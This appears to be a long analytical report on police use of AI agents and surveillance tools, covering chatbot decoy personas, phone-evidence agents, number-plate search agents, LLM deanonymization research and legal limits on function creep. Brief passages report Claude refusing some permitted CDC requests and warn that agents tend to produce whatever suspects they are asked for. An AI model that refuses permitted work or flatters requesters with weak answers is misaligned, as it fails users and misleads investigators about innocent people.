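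The agents do different jobs. Massive Blue's Overwatch talks to suspects, and Cellebrite's Genesis reads evidence the police have already collected. Flock Safety is testing an agent that can look for suspects in records of where people have driven. An agent that helps police choose whom to investigate can affect many more innocent people than one that reads a suspect's phone.

### Fake teenagers and fake protesters

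Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, runs fictional characters that chat with people online so that police can gather evidence against them. The company calls it an "AI-powered force multiplier for public safety". Mike McGraw, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that the main goal was to bring criminals to justice and help trafficking victims.

According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the software scans social media and other open parts of the internet for possible suspects, then approaches them in character. One character, Jason, is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old whose parents came from Ecuador. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) adds that he likes anime, comic books and hiking. A trafficker who takes an interest in Jason might reveal a phone number, a meeting place or a plan to commit a crime. A language model can hold many more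 of these conversations at once than a detective could, and at any hour.

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for Overwatch, which was to provide round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media and up to 50 AI personas "across 3 investigative categories". Liberty Nation reports that the state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant meant to prevent human trafficking. In its 2024 grant round, the department offered police agencies up to $500,000 each for programmes that reduce trafficking (*FY2024 Human Trafficking Program*, 2024), though the money for Overwatch may have come from a different round.

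Massive Blue's personas covered much more than trafficking. Besides a pimp and several escorts, the list included a "college protestor", an "external recruiter for protests" and a "radicalized" activist called Heidi, a lonely, divorced 36-year-old who liked baking. Another persona was a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who spoke their dialect of Arabic.

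It is unclear whether Pinal County or any other customer has used the protest personas, and a sales list mostly shows what a company thinks police will buy. If the county did use them, it spent anti-trafficking money on watching political activity, most of which is legal. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said he was not concerned about escorts or college protesters, and asked what problem the company was trying to solve. He is more persuasive about the protesters than the escorts, because a trafficker might well approach someone who seemed to be selling sex.

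By the summer of 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests. Criminal Legal News reports that Pinal County's sheriff had made none after six months, although his office was following a lead in an arson case, which was outside the grant's purpose. In May 2025, the Lock and Code podcast *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* still reported no arrests, and no later arrest appears to have been publicly credited to the product. At least one company was still offering AI personas to police departments across the country in August 2026, according to WBUR's radio item *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*.

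Six months is a short time for a trafficking investigation, and police may have kept some successes quiet. McGraw said disclosing how the product works could put victims in danger. Pinal County's chief deputy told the elected supervisors who oversee county spending that he could not go into detail, because of trade secrets and because he did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys". Keeping a persona's name secret is reasonable, but traffickers would gain nothing from knowing how many arrests the county had made, or how many of the people its personas talked to were innocent.

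The county was only partly to blame for the gaps in the public record. In 2024 the journalist Jason Koebler asked it for contracts, presentations and any case reports involving Overwatch, in a request published as *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*. The county released documents, mostly emails, and Koebler appealed because the company's presentations and some attachments were missing. The county then asked him to identify what was missing, got no reply and closed the request.

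On the podcast, Emanuel Maiberg, who reported on Overwatch with Koebler, said nobody would believe that adding an AI chatbot would reduce gun crime. The host suggested that human trafficking may invite unproven technology because it is murky. This is plausible, since police count shootings, and a department that bought a chatbot to reduce them would soon find out whether it had worked. Trafficking is largely hidden, and a rise in recorded cases could mean either more crime or better detection. Fighting trafficking is therefore a convenient main selling point for a product with no results, even if the seller is sincere.

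A more recent case suggests that police can use AI to catch people who approach children while an officer still writes the messages. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out a Suspected Predator* (Cole, 2026) reports that police in Livonia, Michigan, arrested a high school maintenance worker who allegedly tried to meet a 15-year-old boy. *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an officer had invented the boy, made a dating profile with an AI-generated photo, and written the messages herself. Police then identified the man with a commercial database and Clearview's face search, and used Flock to track him. The account comes from the officer's sworn statement, and no court has yet tested it.

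The Livonia police did not need an agent that could chat with hundreds of people, because one man had already contacted the profile. Having an officer write the messages also has a legal advantage, because she can testify about why she wrote each one, and nobody can question a language model in the same way. Her testimony could matter at trial, since American courts can acquit a defendant if the police induced him to commit a crime he was not already inclined to commit.

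### Sixteen victims in fifteen minutes

The reported results for Cellebrite's Genesis are better than those for Overwatch. Genesis works on material police have already obtained, including phone copies made with Cellebrite's extraction tools. Investigators ask questions in ordinary language, and the agent searches messages, call records, images, video and documents for answers. It handles more than 35 evidence formats and shows where in the evidence each finding came from, so that investigators can check it.

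When it opened Genesis to selected customers in March 2026, Cellebrite (2026) quoted a counter-terrorism detective from an Australian police agency who had used Genesis "after a targeted terrorist attack". The detective said it produced leads at a rate and quality that would otherwise have taken "dozens of dedicated, highly experienced analysts". Cellebrite named neither the detective nor the attack. There may be good reasons for that if a trial is coming, but outsiders cannot check the account. The detective did not claim that Genesis had prevented an attack. Finding accomplices afterwards could prevent the next one, but the detective does not mention any arrests in the quotation.

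By June, when Genesis went on general sale, the company had a more specific success to promote, from a child grooming case. Cellebrite (2026) quoted Lieutenant Jerod Abshire of the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, whose team had loaded data from three devices into Genesis. Within 15 minutes, it "surfaced 16 previously unidentified victims". Abshire estimated that reading the data would have taken his investigators two weeks. The case has gone to federal prosecutors.

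This is much better supported than the terrorism story, because a named officer described a specific case whose evidence a court may eventually examine. Language models should also be good at this kind of job. A man who grooms children online may leave thousands of messages, with his victims listed under nicknames among his ordinary contacts. Software can read all the messages and pick out the conversations that look like grooming. If police identify a child two weeks sooner as a result, that may spare the child two weeks of abuse.

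But Abshire compared a measured time with an estimated one, and the 15 minutes did not include checking. Two weeks is about 80 working hours for one investigator. If confirming each victim took an hour, the whole job would take a little over 16 hours with Genesis, about five times faster than reading by hand. That would still be a large gain, but much smaller than the 300-fold gain you get by comparing 80 hours with 15 minutes.

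Nobody has reported how many victims a manual review of the same devices would have found. It might have found the same 16, more, or fewer. It is also unclear whether any of the names Genesis produced were wrong. Missing a victim is the more serious problem, because an investigator can check the people an agent lists but can't easily notice those it leaves out. An investigator who trusts a list of 16 may also be less likely to keep looking.

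Jim Hill, who runs the forensic laboratory at the prosecutor's office in Ocean County, New Jersey, said Genesis had cut months of analysis to an hour, and that his team still validates everything. Cellebrite chose both officers from more than 800 people at about 300 agencies who had early access, so their cases are probably among the best results.

Those agencies were also using Genesis for drug cases, murders, human trafficking and cold cases. By August 2026 Cellebrite was also selling it to companies for investigating fraud and insider threats (employees or contractors who misuse their access). The company's March announcement had already listed fraud, theft of intellectual property and internal company investigations among the uses of its technology. A company may have good reason to investigate theft by an employee, but the 16 victims in Louisiana are not evidence that Genesis can distinguish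 an employee who steals from one who has complained about the boss.

### The car at Brown University

Flock Safety, whose partnership with Ring ended after the lost-dog advertisement, runs number plate cameras in more than 6,000 American communities. Each camera photographs passing cars, reads their plates, and records the time and place. The system alerts police when a plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Officers can also search the stored records, including those shared by other forces, to see where a car has been.

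Flock has made these records easier to search. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes a feature called Freeform, which searches for whatever an officer types, including what someone was wearing. In August 2025 the company announced AI software that answers questions in ordinary language and finds a few dozen relevant images within seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Flock says it does not use facial recognition.

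Flock promotes its cameras for finding missing people and solving violent crimes, and they have helped in some serious cases. On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Police had no name for several days. Then a man who had run into the suspect near the campus before the attack described the suspect's car, a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Police searched the city's Flock cameras for it, traced it to a car rental company and got the renter's name. On 18 December they found him dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire. He had also killed a professor near Boston on 15 December.

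The cameras helped by turning a description of the car into a plate number. Police could have looked for the car in footage from shops and homes instead, but that would probably have taken longer, and they had to assume the gunman might kill again. He had been dead for about two days when they found him, so the search ended the manhunt but did not prevent another killing. The search also depended on the witness, because the cameras had recorded the car all along but nobody had known to look for it.

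Flock has made the much broader claim that its technology helps to solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. That figure came from a study that its own employees conducted and two academics oversaw. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later told a journalist that police records were too varied and incomplete for a meaningful statistical analysis. Even with perfect records, a count of solved cases involving Flock would not show how many the police would have solved without it.

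Number plate cameras also make mistakes. In a trial in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, 37 per cent of the alerts from fixed cameras were misreads. The cameras were not Flock's, and the technology has improved since then, but some errors are unavoidable when a dirty 2 can look like a 7. In Española, New Mexico, police handcuffed a 12-year-old girl after a camera misread a 2 as a 7 on the plate of the car she was in.

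Even a very low error rate can produce many false alerts. In Oakland, California, 293 cameras read license plates more than 638 million times in 2025, according to SlashGear, and hardly any of those reads flagged a real crime. If one read in 100,000 wrongly matched a wanted plate, Oakland's police would get more than 6,000 false alerts a year, or about 17 a day. An officer can prevent most of the harm by comparing the photo with the plate number before stopping anyone.

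Only a tiny proportion of reads flagged a crime, so each useful alert requires tracking many innocent people. Oakland's cameras average about four reads a day for every resident. The low proportion does not by itself prove that the cameras are useless, because any system that records every car will mostly record innocent drivers.

### What officers type in the box

Flock keeps an audit log of searches, including the reason the officer gave. In May 2025 an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 80,000 cameras around the country for a woman, and gave as the reason that she "had an abortion". The woman had ended the pregnancy herself, and the sheriff said the search was a welfare check because her family feared she might bleed to death.

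Documents released later made that explanation look incomplete. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" over the foetus and discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, but learned that Texas law did not allow it. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* found that the office had used another AI product, Axon's Draft One, to help write its report on the incident, including a summary of a discussion of "the legal implications of the situation".

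The deputies may also have been worried about the woman's health. A single search can serve both purposes, so a sympathetic reason is hard to disprove. The public learned about the other purpose only because the officer had typed something revealing into the log and reporters then obtained the case file. If the officer had typed "welfare check", the search would have looked like the rescues that Flock advertises.

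Most entries get much less attention. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police labeled searches for people in cars and on foot as loitering. Some of those people may have been casing houses or selling drugs, but someone who is just hanging around is a much less serious matter than a missing child or a gunman. These searches can only be a very small share of all Flock searches, so they show that officers use the cameras for minor matters, but not that they do so most of the time.

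Officers have also used the system for private reasons. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* cites an August 2026 Washington Post report that at least 50 law enforcement officials had been accused of or charged with misusing number plate readers, and that 46 of the cases involved Flock's cameras. Some officials had allegedly stalked former partners. The total is small for a technology used by thousands of agencies, but it includes only people who were caught, which requires someone to check the log.

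Volunteers have started doing some of that checking. The website Have I Been Flocked lets drivers find out whether police have searched for their plates. Its organisers have asked more than 6,500 agencies for their logs and warn that the logs they have received are incomplete and often redacted.

On 13 August 2026, Flock announced new safeguards. It is cutting the default time it keeps data to seven days and adding automatic lockouts for unusual activity. By the end of the year, officers will have to attach a case code to each search. These changes should make it harder to stalk someone, because an officer who looks up a former partner every day may trigger a lockout and will have to find a case code to use.

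The shorter storage period would not necessarily have kept police from finding the Brown gunman, because they found him five days after the shooting. But a shorter period could hurt investigations of crimes that victims report weeks later. The case codes would probably not have stopped the Texas search, because the deputies had opened a case. A code can show that an investigation exists, but someone still has to decide whether the investigation justifies searching 80,000 cameras.

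### Searching without a suspect

The new safeguards may not suit Flock's next product, OS Investigate, which can start a search from a pattern of behaviour instead of a particular car. WIRED revealed the product in August 2026. According to The Next Web, the magazine's reporters reconstructed it from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The files contained the agent's search forms and its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that an officer can use or edit. They did not include the instructions given to the AI model or the checks that run on Flock's servers, so the finished product may refuse some of the requests in those prompts.

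The agent can combine the camera records with police case files, arrest records, emergency calls, ballistics results and commercial databases about people's identities. Some searches start traditionally, with a plate. But 19 of the prompts WIRED examined are for finding patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the agent lists matching people or vehicles. It can then add names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

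One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, presumably to catch organised shoplifters. Suppose a town has 50,000 cars, 10 of them belong to shoplifters, and all 10 fit the pattern. If just 2 per cent of the other cars also fit it, the agent would list about 1,010 cars, of which only one in a hundred would belong to a shoplifter. The officer would also have the addresses and relatives of about 1,000 people who were not shoplifters.

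Pattern searches are much more useful when they start from particular crimes. If one car in a hundred passes near any given burglary, the chance that an innocent car was near five separate burglaries is about one in 10 billion, assuming the sightings are independent. The real chance is higher, because delivery vans and local residents pass the same places every day. But a car that turns up at all five is still a good lead, and may be the only one when no witness saw a plate. Some of Flock's older products do something similar. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes features that look for vehicles seen in several places or often seen together, and warns that these features use the cameras "to generate suspicion".

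Another of the agent's prompts searches for possible witnesses by finding the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. This use is sympathetic, because a regular visitor may have seen something important without realising it, as the man at Brown had. But the search would still give police a list of people who had done nothing but drive through the area. Flock's new default is to keep data for half that time, so an agency that wanted to use the prompt as written would have to keep its records for longer.

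The hardest prompt to defend has the agent map the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years, then prepare a detailed "workup" on three of them. Detectives have always watched repeat offenders, and a few people do commit a large share of crimes, but an arrest is not a conviction. Police will also arrest people more often if they already watch them closely, which would put those people on the list again.

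Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said that OS Investigate was separate from the number plate product and still in development with a small group of law enforcement partners, and that its capabilities might change before a wider release. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* and Bonk's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (2026) also say it is being tested. It would be unfair to judge it as a finished product. Neither Flock nor the agencies trying it out have published results that could be weighed against the concerns.

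For years, according to The Next Web, the company assured people that its cameras could not identify or follow anyone. Communities accepted the cameras on that basis. An agent that connects the cameras' records to names and addresses can do what the company said the cameras could not. Lewbel's point that the products are separate therefore does little to reconcile the agent with the company's assurance, though the assurance may be literally true of the cameras themselves.

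Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, worries that an officer who asks an agent whether there are any criminal patterns may get a different answer from one who tells it to find some. Language models tend to give people what they ask for, so an agent told to produce three suspects will probably produce three, even if the evidence against all of them is weak.

### A few dollars a name

Agents also make it cheap to identify the person behind an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had revealed in their posts. The agent could search the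 web and compare what it found.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The researchers say it used the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, and did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying to identify 10,000 accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000. If a person needed three hours for each account, the same job would take about 15 years of full-time work.

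The researchers point out that these accounts were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users, correctly identifying between 25 and 52 per cent of them. In a more realistic test, the researchers used anonymised interviews with scientists. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33, but nobody could fully verify the matches.

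Wrong names make up a larger share of the agent's answers when it finds fewer right ones. In the main test, about one answer in ten was wrong. The researchers argue that a careful attacker can expect wrong guesses about as often on ordinary accounts as on the easy ones in this test. The agent would then still name the wrong person for about 7 accounts in every 100. If it named the right person for only 10 in every 100, about four in ten of its answers would be wrong. A police officer who relied on the published figure of 90 per cent would trust those answers far too much.

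This was academic research and not a police product, and the researchers withheld their agent and exact prompts to prevent misuse. But the method works regardless of why someone wants the name, so police could use it to identify a man who grooms children under a false name, or the anonymous organiser of a protest. Agents also largely remove the several hours of work per person that used to discourage police from identifying people they had little reason to care about.

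### Tests with known answers

None of the results reported for Overwatch or Genesis comes from an independent evaluation, and OS Investigate has no reported results. Lermen and colleagues could count their agent's mistakes because they knew the right answers in advance. Police could test Genesis similarly on old cases in which investigators have already identified the victims as thoroughly as they could. The testers would give the agent the same devices and count the victims it found, the victims it missed and the people it wrongly listed. They would also record how long one group of investigators took with the agent and another took without it, including the time spent on checking.

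OS Investigate needs a different test, because the main risk is to people who have nothing to do with a crime. An agency could run the tool's pattern searches on data from past months whose crimes the police later solved, and count how many of the listed drivers were involved. It could also compare the list with one made by an experienced analyst.

Overwatch would be the hardest of the three to test, because its personas talk to real people and there is no list of right answers. A county could still assign some of its leads at random to AI personas and the rest to undercover officers, then compare the two, at equal spending, on convictions, victims found and innocent people drawn into conversations.

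## Why do uses spread beyond the first purpose, and do legal limits stop it?

Uses spread mainly because once a system has been funded for its first purpose, almost any other use adds little cost. Legal limits often slow this spread and have occasionally stopped it. They work best when they allow few exceptions, or when someone outside the police can find out about a new use and block it.

### Why the second use is cheap

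Suppose a city spends $500,000 a year on a face search system to find missing children, and runs 50 searches at $10,000 each. Many people would gladly pay that. But once the system is running, a search for a shoplifter takes only a few minutes of an officer's time. Almost any police purpose is worth a few minutes, including purposes for which nobody would have bought the system.

Sellers have their own reasons to add uses. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a report for the ACLU (Stanley and Yu, 2026), describes how Flock and Axon ended their partnership in early 2025 and became rivals. Axon sells body cameras and Tasers, and both companies now sell number plate readers, cameras, drones and software for emergency calls. Both want to provide the "operating system" of a police department. By one count, 82 per cent of American police agencies already have body cameras, so a company that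 wants to keep growing has to sell them new ways to use the footage. It can also add functions to equipment it has already installed. Number plate readers, for example, are starting to collect video, and if a change like that arrives as a software update, a city council may never get to vote on it.

The ACLU has long opposed much of this technology, and most of the abuses Stanley and Yu list are things companies could do, with no evidence that they have done them. But the companies advertise their expansion, so readers don't have to trust the ACLU on that point.

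Stored data also attracts new users. Before a city installs cameras, people argue about whether to record everyone. Afterwards, a detective investigating a murder asks to use footage the police already have, and that request is much harder to refuse. Each new user can bring a prominent case of their own to justify access.

Secrecy keeps people from objecting in time. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops makes this central to function creep, which he defines in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning. A hospital that uses a missing-persons database to identify an unconscious patient puts the database to a new use but hardly transforms it. Koops also points out that the term is pejorative. People who use it are saying that a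 change which looks like more of the same is a change of kind and needs debate.

By Koops's definition, an openly announced expansion may not be function creep. In October 2026 the UK's immigration enforcement service set rules for its use of live facial recognition, covering watchlists, accuracy and cooperation with the police (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). The technology has plainly spread beyond catching wanted criminals, but people can debate the new use because the government made it public. They can't do that when an officer's report describes a search only as "investigative techniques".

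### When is a slippery slope a fallacy?

Defenders of a tool often reply that critics are making a slippery-slope argument, and that people should judge the proposed use on its merits and ban any bad use if it comes. That is a fair objection to a critic who says only that face searches for missing children will end in a police state. A long chain of predictions is also less likely to come true than it sounds. If each of four steps has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 24 per cent.

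A prediction that a surveillance tool will spread to new uses is much stronger if it specifies who would want the next use, why the first use makes it easier, and what stops them now. In a 2003 article on slippery slopes, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh used street cameras as an example. Voters might refuse to pay for a network of cameras with facial recognition, but once the city owns the cameras for another purpose, they only have to pay for the software. Some voters who would have rejected the cameras and software together will then support adding the software, even if nobody has been dishonest.

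Surveillance does not always expand, even when there is a plausible mechanism for it. Barlow suspected that a compulsory version of the Clipper chip would follow the voluntary one. Congress never made the chip compulsory, though officials kept asking for access to encrypted messages. Critics also tend to remember the tools that spread, just as sellers remember the rescues. Nobody seems to have counted how many surveillance tools stayed within their first purpose, so a good mechanism is a reason to think spread is likely, but not evidence of how often it happens or how much harm it does.

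"Ban it later" is a good answer only if bans work, and legislators, city councils and companies have tried several kinds.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Parliament backed a complete ban on live facial recognition in public in June 2023, but accepted exceptions that December in a deal with member states, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The resulting law, the AI Act, bans police from using it in public places except for three purposes, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least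 four years. These include murder and the sexual exploitation of children, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime.

The Act's exceptions mostly cover the main cases used to promote the technology. Someone who wanted to justify a permanent network of face-scanning cameras in Europe would cite the same crimes, and the Act makes them legal grounds for an exception.

The EU AI Act also requires a country to pass a law allowing such searches before its police can carry them out. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database, although *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* lets them register later in urgent cases. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for an "express and specific authorisation", so a general permit to scan a city's streets would not be enough.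 In an emergency, the police can start scanning without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the results if it is refused.

Whoever approves a search has to weigh the harm of not searching against the effect on everyone who walks past. Negri and colleagues suggest adapting a rule from weather forecasting, under which precautions are justified if their cost, divided by the loss they would prevent, is less than the probability of the bad event. In their version, the cost is the loss of privacy, which grows with the number of people scanned.

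Suppose that scanning a station for a day does 1 unit of harm to privacy, that finding a kidnapped child is worth 1,000 units, and that finding a bicycle thief is worth 2. The scan is then justified if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the child, or more than a 1 in 2 chance of finding the thief. The numbers are invented, and nobody can really measure privacy this way, but the example shows why a judge should ask what makes the police think the child will be at that station. Otherwise, a serious enough crime could justify scanning almost anywhere.

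The ban has applied since February 2025. More of the Act became enforceable in August 2026, including rules on labelling deepfakes (McConvey, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe’s technology strategy*). Police are now starting to use the exceptions. In southern Sweden they planned to begin live facial recognition in autumn 2026, and a police manager hoped it would help catch contract killers (Gräsberg, 2026, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). The Swedish Bar Association had objected to parts of the proposed law, including letting prosecutors grant permission without a public representative taking part. This objection is serious because prosecutors usually want to catch the same suspects as the police.

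Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition by 1 October, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), after a dispute that summer over the technology and the AI Act (Euronews, *KI-Gesetz der EU*, 2026). There does not yet seem to be a public count of the searches judges have approved or refused in any EU country, so it is too early to say whether requiring approval prevents many searches.

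The Act is much less strict about recorded footage. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban covers live searches, while searches of stored images fall under separate rules. In Austria, for example, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The digital rights group epicenter.works complained, and reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled the search unlawful. The law was enforced only after the harm was done, and only because someone found out about the search and complained.

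Even so, the Act makes it hard to expand live searches quietly. The cameras may already be in place, but adding shoplifting to the list of crimes would take a public amendment to EU law.

### City councils

In the United States, more than 20 cities and counties require their police to get the local council's approval before buying surveillance technology. The police usually have to publish a policy on what they will use it for, then report each year on how they used it. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also banned city agencies from using facial recognition.

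Some police forces got around such rules. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since the ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which had restricted the technology in 2020, police had received the results of at least 13. Even if the counts are incomplete, these are very few searches for large police forces over several years. Having to ask another agency each time probably deterred most of the searches police would otherwise have run.

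New Orleans had a more serious failure. In 2022 its council allowed face searches for violent crimes and required the police to report on them. From 2023, officers also received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras run by a local non-profit, which helped them make dozens of arrests. They left these arrests out of their reports, and the council did not properly learn about the practice until The Washington Post investigated in 2025. Many of the arrests may have been for serious crimes, and the police could have asked the council to change the rule instead of using a system it was not supervising.

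Councils can end the use of a surveillance tool more easily when its approval expires automatically. Austin had approved number plate cameras only as a trial, and in June 2025 the city dropped a proposal to renew the trial after public opposition. Because the approval was temporary, opponents did not have to persuade a majority to give up a tool that police were already using.

### Sellers' contracts

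Sellers can limit uses in their contracts, as NSO says it does, or in their software, as Flock has promised to do with case codes. If the system runs on their own servers, they can easily notice a new use. Objecting is harder for sellers, because they would lose revenue by cutting off the customer.

The contracts also limit what the seller may do with the data, but outsiders can rarely check whether it complies. Flock says it "will not share, sell, or access your data", with exceptions for support and maintenance. But Stanley and Yu report that records obtained by a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, indicated that Flock employees regularly watched live video from customers' cameras, including some at the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. The security research company IPVM wants to test Flock's cameras independently but cannot simply buy one, because Flock controls them through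 its cloud service.

That control can also help enforce a limit. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it cut off the unit's access to some services. It could do that quickly, whereas Cellebrite had no easy way to switch off devices that worked offline in Russia. But Microsoft acted only after the newspaper's investigation and protests by Microsoft staff, and by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

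### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

AI developers set similar limits in their usage policies, and in 2026 one of these caused a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy that applied to them allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition was purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

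In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. An AI agent could cheaply combine such records on millions of people, and every step might be legal.

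The government mainly argued that an AI company should not set the limits on surveillance, because that is the job of Congress and the courts, and voters can remove the president but not the company's head. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no vendor would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had expected officials to phone for permission in real time if they needed an exception, which would be dangerous in a military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Restrictions can still get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had to fix the problem.

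The government could have bought from another company, as Anthropic acknowledged. Instead, on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it. In August the California court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the department had acted over an essential contract term, and that elected and appointed leaders must balance the risks. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not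 decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the agreement allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that this wording seemed to leave out data bought from brokers. Three days later OpenAI announced an addition under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The addition also covers purchased data. The department also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

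Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what the word "intentionally" leaves out. An analyst who looks for a foreign spy in purchased location data will also process the records of many Americans, and could say that tracking them was not intentional. The word "mass" in Anthropic's term is also unclear, because nobody has said how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

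OpenAI's limit is easier to enforce than Anthropic's was, at least in theory. The model runs only on cloud servers, OpenAI's classifiers check its use, and staff with security clearances are involved. The company says this lets it verify for itself that the department respects the limits. The department seems to have wanted fewer obstacles. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document. OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

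There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used either company's model for mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI says officials told it they consider such surveillance illegal. So nobody knows whether either limit has prevented anything. Anthropic kept its restriction but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. A company's refusal can keep its own product out of a surveillance programme, but it can stop the programme only if no rival sells something nearly as good. OpenAI's agreement binds only the Pentagon, so it does not limit what the FBI or ICE can do with AI.

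### Limits that held

A 2008 Illinois law forbids companies to collect people's face or fingerprint data without consent. It has been unusually effective because anyone affected can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, without waiting for a regulator or proving a financial loss. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the law over its photo-tagging feature. In another settlement under the law, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies and not to supply Illinois police for five years, but it could keep selling to police in other states.

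Germany's motorway toll system is a better test, because the police had a strong reason to want the data. The system records where trucks travel, and by law, authorities may use the records only for tolls. No one may hand them over or seize them under any other law, even for a murder investigation. From 2008 a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on motorways, seriously wounding at least one person. Toll records could have shown which trucks had been near several of the shootings, but the police could not use them. Instead, they set up number plate readers on the affected routes and arrested him in 2013. The head of the federal police then called for access to toll data in serious cases, but parliament left the ban in place.

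The ban probably held because it had no exception for serious crime that officials could gradually widen, and because the toll operator had nothing to gain from helping the police. A defence lawyer could also have easily spotted and challenged evidence from toll records. Because of the ban, a dangerous man may have stayed free for longer.

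## How should a flagship use case count when an AI benefit is claimed?

A flagship case shows that a tool can succeed but provides very little evidence of how often it does. Nearly all sellers have a success story, and they will lead with their best one whether or not their tool is effective.

### What a good story proves

Suppose a police chief thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI tool helps investigators. The seller then describes a case in which the tool found an abused child. This story should raise the chief's estimate less if many sellers of useless tools could tell a similar one.

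Suppose 95 per cent of effective tools come with such a story, and so do 85 per cent of ineffective ones. Out of 1,000 tools like this one, 300 work, and 285 of those have a story, as do 595 of the 700 that don't work. Of the 880 tools with a story, 285 work, or about 32 per cent, so the chief's estimate should rise from 30 per cent to 32.

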